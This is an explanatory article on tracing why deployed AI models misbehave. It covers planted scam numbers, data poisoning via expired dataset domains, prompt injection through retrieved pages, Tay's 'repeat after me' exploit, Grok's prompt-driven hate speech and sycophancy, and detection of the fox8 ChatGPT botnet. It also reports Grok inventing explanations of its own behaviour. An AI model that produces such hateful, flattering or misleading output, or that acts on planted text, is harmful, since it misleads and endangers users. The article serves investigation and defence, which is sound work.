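# Coordinated manipulation or ordinary data: finding out why a deployed AI model misbehaved

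## What an investigator has to establish

In the study of AI failures, attribution means finding out which input led a model already in use to give a harmful answer, who supplied that input, and what they were trying to do. Most recent cases involve large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word and answer a question by making that prediction repeatedly. Such a model can give the same wrong answer for different reasons, and investigators can seldom tell which from the answer alone.

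A wrong telephone number is a typical case. Alex Rivlin, a business owner, wanted to book a shuttle for a cruise and looked up Royal Caribbean's customer support on Google. The AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes above the search results, gave him a number. Android Authority reported that he rang it and gave his card details to the person who answered, and that unauthorised purchases then appeared on the card. *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, describes repeated similar cases. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, October 2026) still reported travellers who had lost thousands of dollars.

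There are three possible explanations for an AI Overview that gives a wrong phone number for Royal Caribbean. The first is coordinated manipulation, in which people act together to place or steer several inputs in order to change what a model does. Here, a fraud ring would have posted the number beside Royal Caribbean's name on many websites so that the AI Overview would pick it up. The second is ambient data, meaning the text, feedback and web pages that a model ordinarily encounters and that nobody arranged in order to affect it. An old forum post with two digits swapped would be enough. The third is a change by the developer to the model's instructions or rewards, such as telling it to print a number where it used to link to the company's own page.

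Most people suspect that the scam numbers were planted. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) relayed the view that fraudsters are "likely" publishing them on low-profile sites next to the names of large companies. That view is inferred from how the summaries work, not from tracing a particular answer to a particular page. Very similar errors also occur with no apparent fraudster involved. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) described a user who asked for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's number from Meta's assistant. Gizmodo (2026) described a software developer in Israel who began to get customer service calls because Google's Gemini was giving out his number. The usual explanation there, also an assumption, is that personal details in the training text had resurfaced.

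### Where the cause can enter

The input at fault can reach a model at five points: the text it first learns from, the examples and feedback used in later training, live learning from its users, pages fetched to answer a question, and the prompt.

In pretraining, the first stage of learning, developers collect text from across the internet, filter it, and train the model on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). No staff could read all of the text. Some of it is simply bad, and some may have been planted to change the model's behaviour, which is called data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes one way to do this. Publishers of training datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and put new content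 there before anyone downloads it.

Post-training is everything after that first pass. People write example answers for the system to imitate. Others compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices and uses its scores as rewards, and the main model shifts towards whatever scores well. All three explanations can apply here. Raters could collude, ordinary raters could honestly prefer a pleasant answer to a true one, or the developer could set the reward badly.

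Live learning means that a system keeps updating itself from what its users send. Most current chatbots do not learn this way; their developers gather feedback and retrain them in rounds. Microsoft's chatbot Tay did learn live, in 2016, and many security tools do too. NIST reports that attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter, and that someone submitted near-identical samples of one ransomware family to the VirusTotal scanning service until it misclassified that family.

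Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by web search, when a user asks a question. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system finds documents that match the question, appends them to it, and asks the model to answer from them. This doesn't change the model itself, so a bad page can affect answers as soon as the search finds it, and it stops affecting them once the search no longer returns it.

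That leaves the prompt, which consists of the user's message and, before it, the developer's system prompt, a set of standing instructions about how the model should behave. In February 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to leave out results that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, traced this to an employee's edit of the system prompt, which users spotted and the company reversed. A sentence hidden in a retrieved web page can also act as an instruction because, as NIST explains, a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

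Lian Yunbo, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, advises starting with a broader distinction, between problems that arose while the model was learning and those that arose while it was gathering material to answer. He was speaking in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation of companies that sell mentions in AI answers. Where a product allows it, turning off web search and repeating the question is an easy way to start.

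### Cause, author and coordination

An investigator has to establish which input caused the behaviour, who put it there, and whether a group acted together to affect the model. Answering one of these questions does not answer the next, but accounts of incidents often treat them as a single question.

Suppose a gardening chatbot tells people to water their cacti every day. The developer sees in the log that the chatbot fetched the same web page before every such answer. Blocking the page stops the advice, so the page is clearly the cause. But the page doesn't name its author and its owner has let the domain lapse, so nobody can tell who wrote it or why.

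Suppose a former bakery employee admits to writing fifty posts claiming that the bakery has closed, and a chatbot tells customers the same thing. The investigator knows who wrote the posts and why. But the log shows that the chatbot relied on an out-of-date map listing and never fetched the posts, so they had no effect on its answer.

Coordination can likewise be certain without explaining a model's behaviour. Twenty people may agree in a group chat to post that a polluted lake is safe for swimming, hoping that chatbots will repeat it, while the chatbots go on giving the health authority's warning. Or a fan club may organise hundreds of five-star reviews to push a film up a shop's rankings, and a chatbot may then recommend the film. The reviews changed the chatbot's answer, but the fans weren't trying to influence a model, so for the model the reviews are ambient data. The scam telephone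 numbers raise the same doubt, because fraudsters may have put them online to deceive people reading ordinary search results, and the AI Overview may only have picked them up incidentally.

Planting often fails in practice too. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week. Posts on other topics mostly failed. The invented concept may have succeeded because it was an extreme data void, a topic on which a search finds little reliable material.

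Even when planted text reaches the model, its effect varies. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) put false answers into retrieved documents, using five kinds of attack on six models, and sorted each response by whether the model declined to answer, gave the planted answer, or gave an answer that matched nothing planted. On one set of questions, open models such as Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 frequently gave the planted answer, while OpenAI's gpt-5-mini mostly declined. On another set, with more varied and noisier documents, most models gave many more answers that matched nothing planted. Such answers are hard to handle with traceback, which starts from a known bad output and works back to the inputs responsible.

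A single person can also manipulate a model deliberately, without coordinating with anyone. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, recalls a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot dog eater, a lie he had made up to show how easy this was.

### Removing the suspected cause

The best evidence about which input caused a behaviour comes from a counterfactual test. The investigator removes the suspected cause, changes nothing else, and checks whether the behaviour disappears.

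How hard it is to test a suspected cause depends on where it entered the system. An investigator can easily withhold a suspect web page and ask the model again, and a developer can restore last week's system prompt in minutes. Training data is harder to test because the model has to be retrained without the suspect examples, which is usually too expensive for a large model. Researchers then fall back on data attribution, which estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour.

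Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun proves little. If the scam number appears in 45 of 50 runs with a page present and in 1 of 50 without it, the page affects the output. If the number appears in 45 of 50 runs both with and without the page, the page may still have contributed, because nine other pages may carry the same number and any one of them could be enough to produce it. The investigator then has to remove all ten together.

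*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an imagined incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted entry in the firm's document store, an instruction slipped into the prompt, a model update or a weak check on transactions, and several of these would be hard to tell apart from the outputs alone. The firm finds that the corrupted entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The model's supplier, which holds the training data, links the steering to poisoned examples. A regulator who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its inputs, and later learns that the supplier has already updated the model.

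The firm has shown only that the entry cannot produce the behaviour alone. The behaviour may still have needed both the entry and the poisoned training. To find out, the firm would have to rerun the original set-up without the entry, which it can do only while the original model still exists.

### Weighing the clues

Often no clean test is available, and none would reveal who planted a page or whether they had help. The investigator has to weigh clues, and Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. In its odds form, with two explanations in play, it reads:

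odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence under manipulation ÷ probability of the evidence under ambient data)

Suppose that of every ten wrong numbers of a certain kind, one comes from coordinated manipulation and nine come from ambient data, so the prior odds of manipulation are 1 to 9. The investigator then finds that dozens of new accounts all posted the number within one week. If such a burst appears in 60% of manipulated cases and in 10% of ambient ones, where a real event might have prompted the posts, it is six times as likely under manipulation. The odds therefore become 6 to 9, and the probability of manipulation is 6 ÷ (6 + 9), or 40%.

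Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 wrong numbers, 10 come from manipulation, and 6 of those show a burst. The other 90 are ambient, and 9 of those show one. So 6 of the 15 cases with a burst come from manipulation. A burst makes manipulation more likely, but still less likely than not, because manipulation was rare to begin with.

The starting odds therefore matter a great deal, but they are usually a guess. NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process, which is a reason to set low odds where the fault lies in training. Planting a web page is much easier. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want every list of candidate causes to include the possibility that the model worked as built and did harm without an attack, so that investigators do not begin by assuming there was one.

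Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not help choose between them. The wrong number alone is close to that, since a plot and a typing error both produce wrong numbers. Who answers the phone is more useful evidence. Someone who claims to be Royal Caribbean and asks for a card number is far more likely if somebody planted the number, while a confused stranger suggests a typing error. Even the fraudulent answer is evidence only of planting, and does little to show whether several people were involved or whether they had an AI model in mind.

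A further clue of the same strength would raise the odds to 36 to 9, or 80%, if it is independent of the earlier evidence. Ten news stories that repeat one rumour, for example, count as only one clue. The 40% assumes that the investigator has already ruled out a change by the developer; otherwise that explanation needs its own share of the probability.

### What depends on the answer

The repair depends most directly on what caused the misbehavior. A developer can block a page, restore a system prompt, redesign a reward, or filter the training data and train again, but none of these helps if it targets the wrong cause. Suspending a hundred accounts, for example, does not fix a badly set reward. Whether the police should look for a fraud ring or customers should complain to the company also depends on the cause, as does who else needs a warning. Planted web pages threaten every company whose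 models read the same web, so those companies need to know about them in a way they don't need to know about one company's botched system prompt.

More than one party can be to blame. Landymore reports a test by the company Podqi, which asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky shops, such as sites impersonating real retailers, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Scammers built many of those shops, but all three products drew on the same web, so much of the difference between them probably comes from how their developers chose and filtered sources.

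Developers have an interest in blaming outsiders, because a company under attack looks less careless than one whose own change went wrong. When Grok began praising Musk absurdly in November 2025, Musk blamed "adversarial prompting". Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* pointed out that he never explained how seemingly straightforward questions could be adversarial. Nolan reported that even for the February edit, which came from inside xAI, the chief engineer blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported that technology companies also denied liability when their search engines and chatbots sent people to fake call centres.

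Campaigners who set out to damage AI models have the opposite interest, because looking powerful brings them recruits and press coverage. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports 46,000 followers for one such group on Reddit. That figure measures how many people like the idea but doesn't show how many answers they have changed.

Companies that sell mentions in AI answers have a similar reason to overstate their effect. One industry figure told Beijing Youth Daily that sellers demonstrate success by asking the chatbot before the campaign, when the client's brand does not appear, and again afterwards, when it does. A model update or an ordinary news story in between could produce the same change. To rule that out, the seller would have to take down the campaign's articles and ask a third time.

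## Tay in 2016 and Grok in 2025: hate speech from two chatbots

In March 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting hate speech on Twitter within a day of its release. In July 2025 Grok did the same on X, formerly Twitter, within a day of an update. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users. Elon Musk also blamed users for Grok's posts, but a few days later his company xAI blamed its own code.

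### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 to chat with Americans aged 18 to 24. The success of XiaoIce, a similar chatbot with 40 million users in China, had encouraged the company, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, by which time Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Some of the tweets praised Hitler. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute on average, far too many for staff to read before they went out.

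Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised. He wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, and that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. PCWorld noted that he did not say how the attack worked. In *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot*, Statt wrote that people "generally believed" that users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, were involved.

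This is thin evidence of coordination. Better evidence would be a 4chan thread that called for the attack and included people who could be matched to accounts that messaged Tay. Microsoft had every message Tay received, so it could have looked for such a match. If it did, it doesn't seem to have published the result.

Many people thought the vulnerability was Tay's response to the words "repeat after me", which let a user make Tay post whatever they typed next. One person can do this alone, so a tweet of this kind isn't evidence that a group was involved or that Tay had learned anything. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that Tay also absorbed the phrases and reused them later. eWeek likewise described Tay as first parroting users and later producing offensive tweets of its own. If that is right, Tay could have sent hateful messages to people who hadn't asked for them.

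If nearly all of Tay's offensive tweets were echoes, Microsoft could have solved most of the problem by switching off one function. If many were not, the fault lay in what Tay had learned, either from its users or from the text Microsoft gave it before launch. There seems to be no public count of either kind, and the famous examples usually circulate without the messages that prompted them. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) lists several, including a photograph of a Nazi leader that Tay captioned "swag alert". That caption may be neither an echo nor learned hatred, because Tay may have added a stock compliment without recognising who was in the picture.

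Microsoft's staff may also have written some of the tweets. According to Wikipedia, Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post noticed several almost identical replies condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, and suspected that employees had begun to edit Tay's output. Even a full archive of the tweets might therefore mix users' words, phrases Tay had learned and lines written by staff, and separating them would require internal logs. There is no sign that Microsoft released those logs, and it started deleting the inflammatory tweets on the first day.

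A patched Tay appeared on Twitter on 30 March, providing a rough test of whether the vulnerability Lee described was the whole cause. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) reports that the same behaviour came back and that Microsoft withdrew the chatbot for good. Either the patch did not close the vulnerability or something else was also wrong. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing what Microsoft changed.

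So users could certainly get Tay to post hateful things. The claims that they acted together and exploited a single flaw rely on Microsoft's account.

### Grok and "white genocide" in May 2025

Grok replies to people on X who tag @grok in a post. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa whatever the question was, and it stopped within hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* described a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary and got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reported that Grok raised the same subject with other users under a video of a cat drinking water and in reply to a question about SpongeBob.

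xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

The replies support most of this. A person asking about baseball is not trying to draw out a speech on South Africa, so users did not steer these answers. Bad training text is also a poor explanation, because the fault began at three in the morning and was gone by evening, and a model's training does not change and change back that quickly. A fault that appears suddenly, affects unrelated questions and then vanishes is consistent with an instruction placed in front of every conversation. Even without a statement from xAI, an outsider could have worked out that the developer had changed something.

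xAI called the change to Grok's prompt "unauthorized", but Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) pointed out that the company did not disclose who had made it, and *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* pointed out that it did not disclose the change itself. Grok told users it had been instructed to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, but language models readily invent explanations of their own behaviour, so this isn't good evidence of what the prompt contained. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* noted that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee.

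After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

The record of the episode on X is now incomplete. *Asking Grok* (2026) assembled 169,137 pairs of user posts and Grok replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, a period that includes the incident, but it had to leave out every pair in which either post could no longer be retrieved. Platformer reported that many of the "white genocide" replies were deleted within hours, so those are the posts most likely to be missing.

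### Four explanations for the posts of 8 July

Musk had been unhappy with Grok's politics for weeks. In June he accused it of "parroting legacy media". *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records his 21 June post asking X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

On Tuesday 8 July, a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok named her as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." CBS News reported that when several users asked what this meant, Grok replied that people with such surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". By evening, Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had shut off its replies.

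Musk's explanation the next day was that "Grok was too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", as Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reported. Late on Friday xAI apologised and blamed an update of 7 July, which had brought back old instructions and made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts". On Saturday Musk complained, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), that he had spent hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying model that xAI trains before adding any instructions.

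Critics had already found a fourth possible cause on GitHub, where xAI published Grok's prompt. Just before the outbreak, xAI had added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Another new line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* argued that these two lines had probably caused the outbreak.

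The four explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | When the hateful replies come | Who gets them | Grok outside X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users manipulated a compliant bot | When users start pushing for them | Mostly people who push | The same requests should work |
| The 7 July update restored old instructions | From about 11 pm Pacific on 7 July until xAI deletes the text | Anyone who tags Grok in a hostile thread | No change |
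| Bad text in the foundation model's training | No sudden start, unless xAI swaps in a new model | Anyone who raises the subject | The same faults |
| The published "politically incorrect" line | From about 6 July until xAI deletes the line | Anyone who asks about politics, even in a calm thread | Change only where the product uses that line |

More than one of these explanations can be true. xAI's explanation includes most of Musk's, because users can more easily manipulate a bot that copies the posts around it.

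### When the replies started

xAI posted an unusually detailed timeline, and *groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces it in full. The update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and they disabled the bot at about 3:13 pm. That makes 16 hours and 13 minutes, which fits the 16 hours in the apology, and the worst posts that journalists collected fall within it.

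Grok produced some antisemitic output before the update that xAI blamed, which brought back the old instructions. On Saturday 5 July, it told a user that Hollywood was full of "propaganda" and "subversive tropes". When another user pressed it to name a group responsible, it pointed to "Jewish executives", according to Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025). *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025) reported this on 6 July, the day before the update, so the update can't have caused that reply. The exchange was much milder than what followed, and the user was trying to get an answer of this kind, so xAI may still be right about what caused the 8 July output.

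The published prompt change does not explain Saturday's Hollywood reply either, because xAI made the change on Sunday 6 July at 7:01 pm Eastern time, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. The remaining explanations are the improvement of 4 July, whose contents Musk never described, and something already in the model. The "divisive facts" that users sent in could have contributed if xAI had already trained Grok on them. In that case, many people would have supplied material to change the model, but at its owner's invitation. Nothing public shows whether xAI used these submissions.

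The timing of the two prompt changes slightly favours xAI's explanation. The published line went in about 31 hours before the update of 7 July. If it had been enough on its own, posts as bad as Tuesday's should have appeared on Monday. According to the reports, the outbreak came on Tuesday. However, Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI nonprofit CivAI quoted in Fortune (2025), placed the published change on Monday, which would narrow the gap. More people were also watching Grok by Tuesday, so they were more likely to find and share a bad reply.

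The way the outbreak ended does little to show which explanation is right, because xAI made several changes at once. It switched off the bot, deleted the old instructions and removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt. The reported times also differ. Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* (2025) put Grok's last public reply at 5:43 pm, two and a half hours after the time xAI gave for disabling the bot. Grok had replied only with images for a short period, which may explain the difference.

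A better test came on 15 July, when xAI put the "politically incorrect" line back. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* lists Grok's blunders and the corrections that followed, but no second outbreak of hate speech after that date. This suggests that the line alone was not enough to cause the first outbreak. The test is imperfect because xAI had meanwhile released a new model, Grok 4, and had said it was now blocking hate speech before Grok posted it.

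### Who got them

Musk was replying to comments that a user had been trying to get Grok to make controversial statements, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Some users were plainly trying to do this. The person who asked which group ran Hollywood wanted a particular answer, and many of those who arrived after the "Steinberg" posts had spread probably did too.

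But manipulation by users is a poor explanation of the first "Steinberg" reply, though it may explain much of the later escalation. The user had asked who was in a picture, and Grok volunteered the remark about her surname. Grok was also wrong about her. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok as early as 2021, four years before the floods. Far-right figures such as Andrew Torba, the founder of the social network Gab, noticed only after Grok had started making such remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

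xAI's explanation copes better with this. The old instructions told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which xAI said made it reinforce hate speech already in the thread. A person could then ask a neutral question and get a hateful answer because of what somebody else had written further up. To check this, one would compare Grok's replies in hostile threads with its replies in calm ones on the same day. That requires the complete threads, and xAI deleted some of Grok's posts, while the account that Grok had tagged as Steinberg's has also gone.

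The largest public collection of Grok's conversations gives some support to the idea of copying. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered over a million tweets from March to early October 2025 and ran Grok's replies through software that detects toxic language. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%. Three people read every flagged reply and found that in most of them, Grok was either playing a character at a user's request or answering an abusive user in the same register. One user, for example, had asked for a translation with curse words in the style of Snoop Dogg. One of the insulting replies refers to 17 March as "today", so Grok could be abusive months before the July update, which may have made an existing tendency worse.

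The software recorded no "identity attacks", although the collection covers 8 July. The collection may have missed them. In July the crawler took only about 150 conversations from each six-hour block, half its usual rate, or around 400 for the 16 hours. Migliarini and colleagues also warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them, and they treat their rate as a lower bound.

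None of this shows that users organised. Musk alleged manipulation but not a coordinated campaign, and nobody seems to have published an analysis of whether the accounts acted together. Thousands of strangers who see the same viral post and try the bot themselves can look much like a campaign.

### Grok outside X

xAI stated that the fault affected "no other services" that used a Grok model. If so, this is the best single piece of evidence against blaming the training text. The same model would have been running elsewhere without the old instructions, and behaving normally. But the only source for it is xAI, and users elsewhere were not asking their questions inside angry public threads.

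In an independent test, The New York Times put 41 political survey questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, the interface that lets programmers use the model directly. It combined the model with the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. According to The Decoder, Grok without those prompts gave much more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So the political slant of the version on X came largely from its instructions. However, a model can answer survey questions neutrally and still produce slurs when it imitates a hostile thread.

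Musk's remark about "garbage" is a weak explanation of the timing. He had already complained in June that xAI had trained Grok on "far too much garbage", when he was objecting to answers he considered too left-wing. Training can explain why a model can produce antisemitic stereotypes, but not why Grok started repeating them in public on one particular night. His Saturday post reads more like a complaint about how hard the problem was to fix.

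A week later, "MechaHitler" turned up again for an unrelated reason. When people asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the viral meme about its own earlier posts. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and the prompt changes that followed, one of which told Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of past versions. Ordinary jokes and posts about the first incident were enough to cause the new answers, without anyone planting material, because the model treated them as information about itself. Somebody who saw only the answers might well have concluded that the fault of 8 July had come back.

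### Checking the published prompts

The Times could run its experiment only because xAI had published Grok's old prompts, which let outsiders test how different instructions change the chatbot's answers. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 6 July, it said the left had been. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A few sentences of instructions can evidently shift a chatbot's politics, though not always in the direction the developer wants.

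The method works only if the published text is what the bot received, and on 8 July it wasn't. One of the lines that xAI had blamed tells Grok that it is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", but Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, could not find that line in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to update the page automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

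Parts of the restored text do resemble earlier, publicly documented instructions. It included the sentence "You are extremely skeptical", and *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* had reported similar wording in the prompt that xAI published in May. It also included an instruction not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and Fortune described a similar warning in an update from two months before. These similarities make xAI's claim that the instructions were old more believable, but they don't show that the line Willison searched for, which xAI said caused the problem, was also old.

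Publishing a prompt also doesn't reveal the code that assembles it. xAI traced the fault to "a code path upstream" of the bot, where a program attached the old instructions to the current ones. Readers of the GitHub page could not have seen that happen. In May, Renée DiResta had asked for more than prompts in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, including audit trails for a model's outputs. She had also wondered whether xAI's new openness would be "transparency theater".

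Even so, xAI was publishing more than most of its competitors. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their frontier systems. If one of their chatbots had produced hate speech as Grok did, critics would have had no official record of prompt changes to search.

### What rests on xAI's word

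xAI says it ran the right kind of test, removing parts of the instructions in "multiple ablations". It traced the fault to the line about offending people, the instruction to reflect a post's tone and context, and a line telling Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. After deleting the restored text, it simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies to confirm that the problem was gone.

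But xAI did not publish the threads, the outputs or the number of runs, so readers can't tell whether removing one line was enough or all three had to go. Nor did xAI say whether the tests included the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt. Both sets of instructions were live on 8 July. If the outbreak needed both, deleting either the old lines or the new one would have stopped it. A company that tested only the old lines would then have found one real cause and missed the other, which was a deliberate change.

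Outsiders could try to repeat the work. They have the wording of the restored instructions, the published prompt of 6 July and screenshots of some of the threads, and could run each combination of these many times. But they would also need the model as it was that week and the full text of the threads, and only xAI is sure to have both.

The update of 7 July is still the best explanation of the outbreak, since it fits the timing and can account for hateful answers to neutral questions, but it doesn't explain the Hollywood replies of the weekend before. Only xAI can know whether the old instructions came back by accident, or whether an employee acted without permission, as it claimed in May. Outsiders can check even less of Microsoft's account, because the company never said what Tay's vulnerability was.

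## The fox8 botnet: how coordinated accounts are detected

Microsoft blamed Tay's posts on a coordinated attack but published no analysis of the accounts involved. Researchers have ways of looking for groups of accounts that act together, most of them developed on Twitter. Some of these methods failed to detect the fox8 botnet, a network of 1,140 fake Twitter accounts that apparently posted text from ChatGPT, but the accounts left plenty of evidence that other methods could use.

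Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the network by searching for tweets containing the phrase "as an ai language model". ChatGPT used those words when it refused a request, and an operator who posts its output automatically will post the refusals too. The search covered October 2022 to April 2023 and returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts, 76 probably belonged to people who were sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. Yang and Menczer named the network after one of these sites, fox8, and then collected every account that linked to any of the three.

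The researchers chose the accounts for their shared links, so independent evidence that the accounts belonged together has to come from elsewhere. On average, each account followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas follower counts among ordinary users vary enormously. Any two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have replied to each other as two accounts in a comparison group that had also posted the phrase. Many fox8 accounts used selfies taken from Instagram and other sites. The three websites were registered within two days of each other in February 2023 and had the same IP address.

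The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They accidentally posted 1,205 refusals, 81% of which were responses to requests for harmful or hateful text. This doesn't mean that most of their posts were hateful, because those are the requests ChatGPT refuses. The size of the network also doesn't show how many people ran it, since one person with a script could have operated all 1,140 accounts.

### Scoring accounts one at a time

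Many detection tools examine each account separately. They learn from accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans, then score new accounts on their profile, posting habits, contacts and language. Botometer, a widely used tool from Indiana University, uses more than 1,000 features to give each account a score from 0 to 5. When Yang and Menczer ran it on the fox8 accounts with a cut-off of 2.5, it caught almost none of them. Its developers had trained that version before ChatGPT came out, and a fox8 account viewed alone looked like a person's.

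Bot scores already had critics. In 2020 the communication researchers Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer for three months on accounts known to be bots or humans. It often mistook humans for bots and bots for humans, especially among German accounts, and it could classify the same account as human at one time and as a bot at another. They concluded that social scientists who relied on the tool had unknowingly counted many people as bots. Botometer's developers advise against a fixed cut-off and recommend comparing the distribution of scores between groups of accounts. That works for estimating how much of a debate is automated, but it is less useful to an investigator deciding whether to discard a particular contributor's data.

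Yang and Menczer also tried two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the refusals, which ChatGPT had almost certainly written. OpenAI's detector did better. Its average score per account, with a cut-off chosen to suit the data, separated the fox8 accounts from an equal number of human ones fairly well, with an F1 of 0.84. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged accounts that are bots.

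Yang and Menczer then applied the same cut-off of 52.7 to 1,986 accounts drawn from a random sample of tweets, and it flagged 815 (41%). They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors. For example, "Thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60.

### Linking accounts that behave alike

The alternative is to compare accounts with one another. Independent people seldom do the same unusual things, so accounts that keep doing so may be working together. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general procedure. The investigator first guesses what a coordinated group would have in common, such as links, images, retweets or posting times, and then makes a table with a row for each account and a column for each item. Here is an invented one for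 four accounts and four links, where 1 means that the account shared the link:

| Account | Election result | Crypto site | Blog post | Soup recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Everybody shares an election result, so it says little about who is working with whom. The next step therefore gives common items less weight, using a formula known as TF-IDF:

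weight = times the account shared the link × ln(number of accounts ÷ number of accounts that shared the link)

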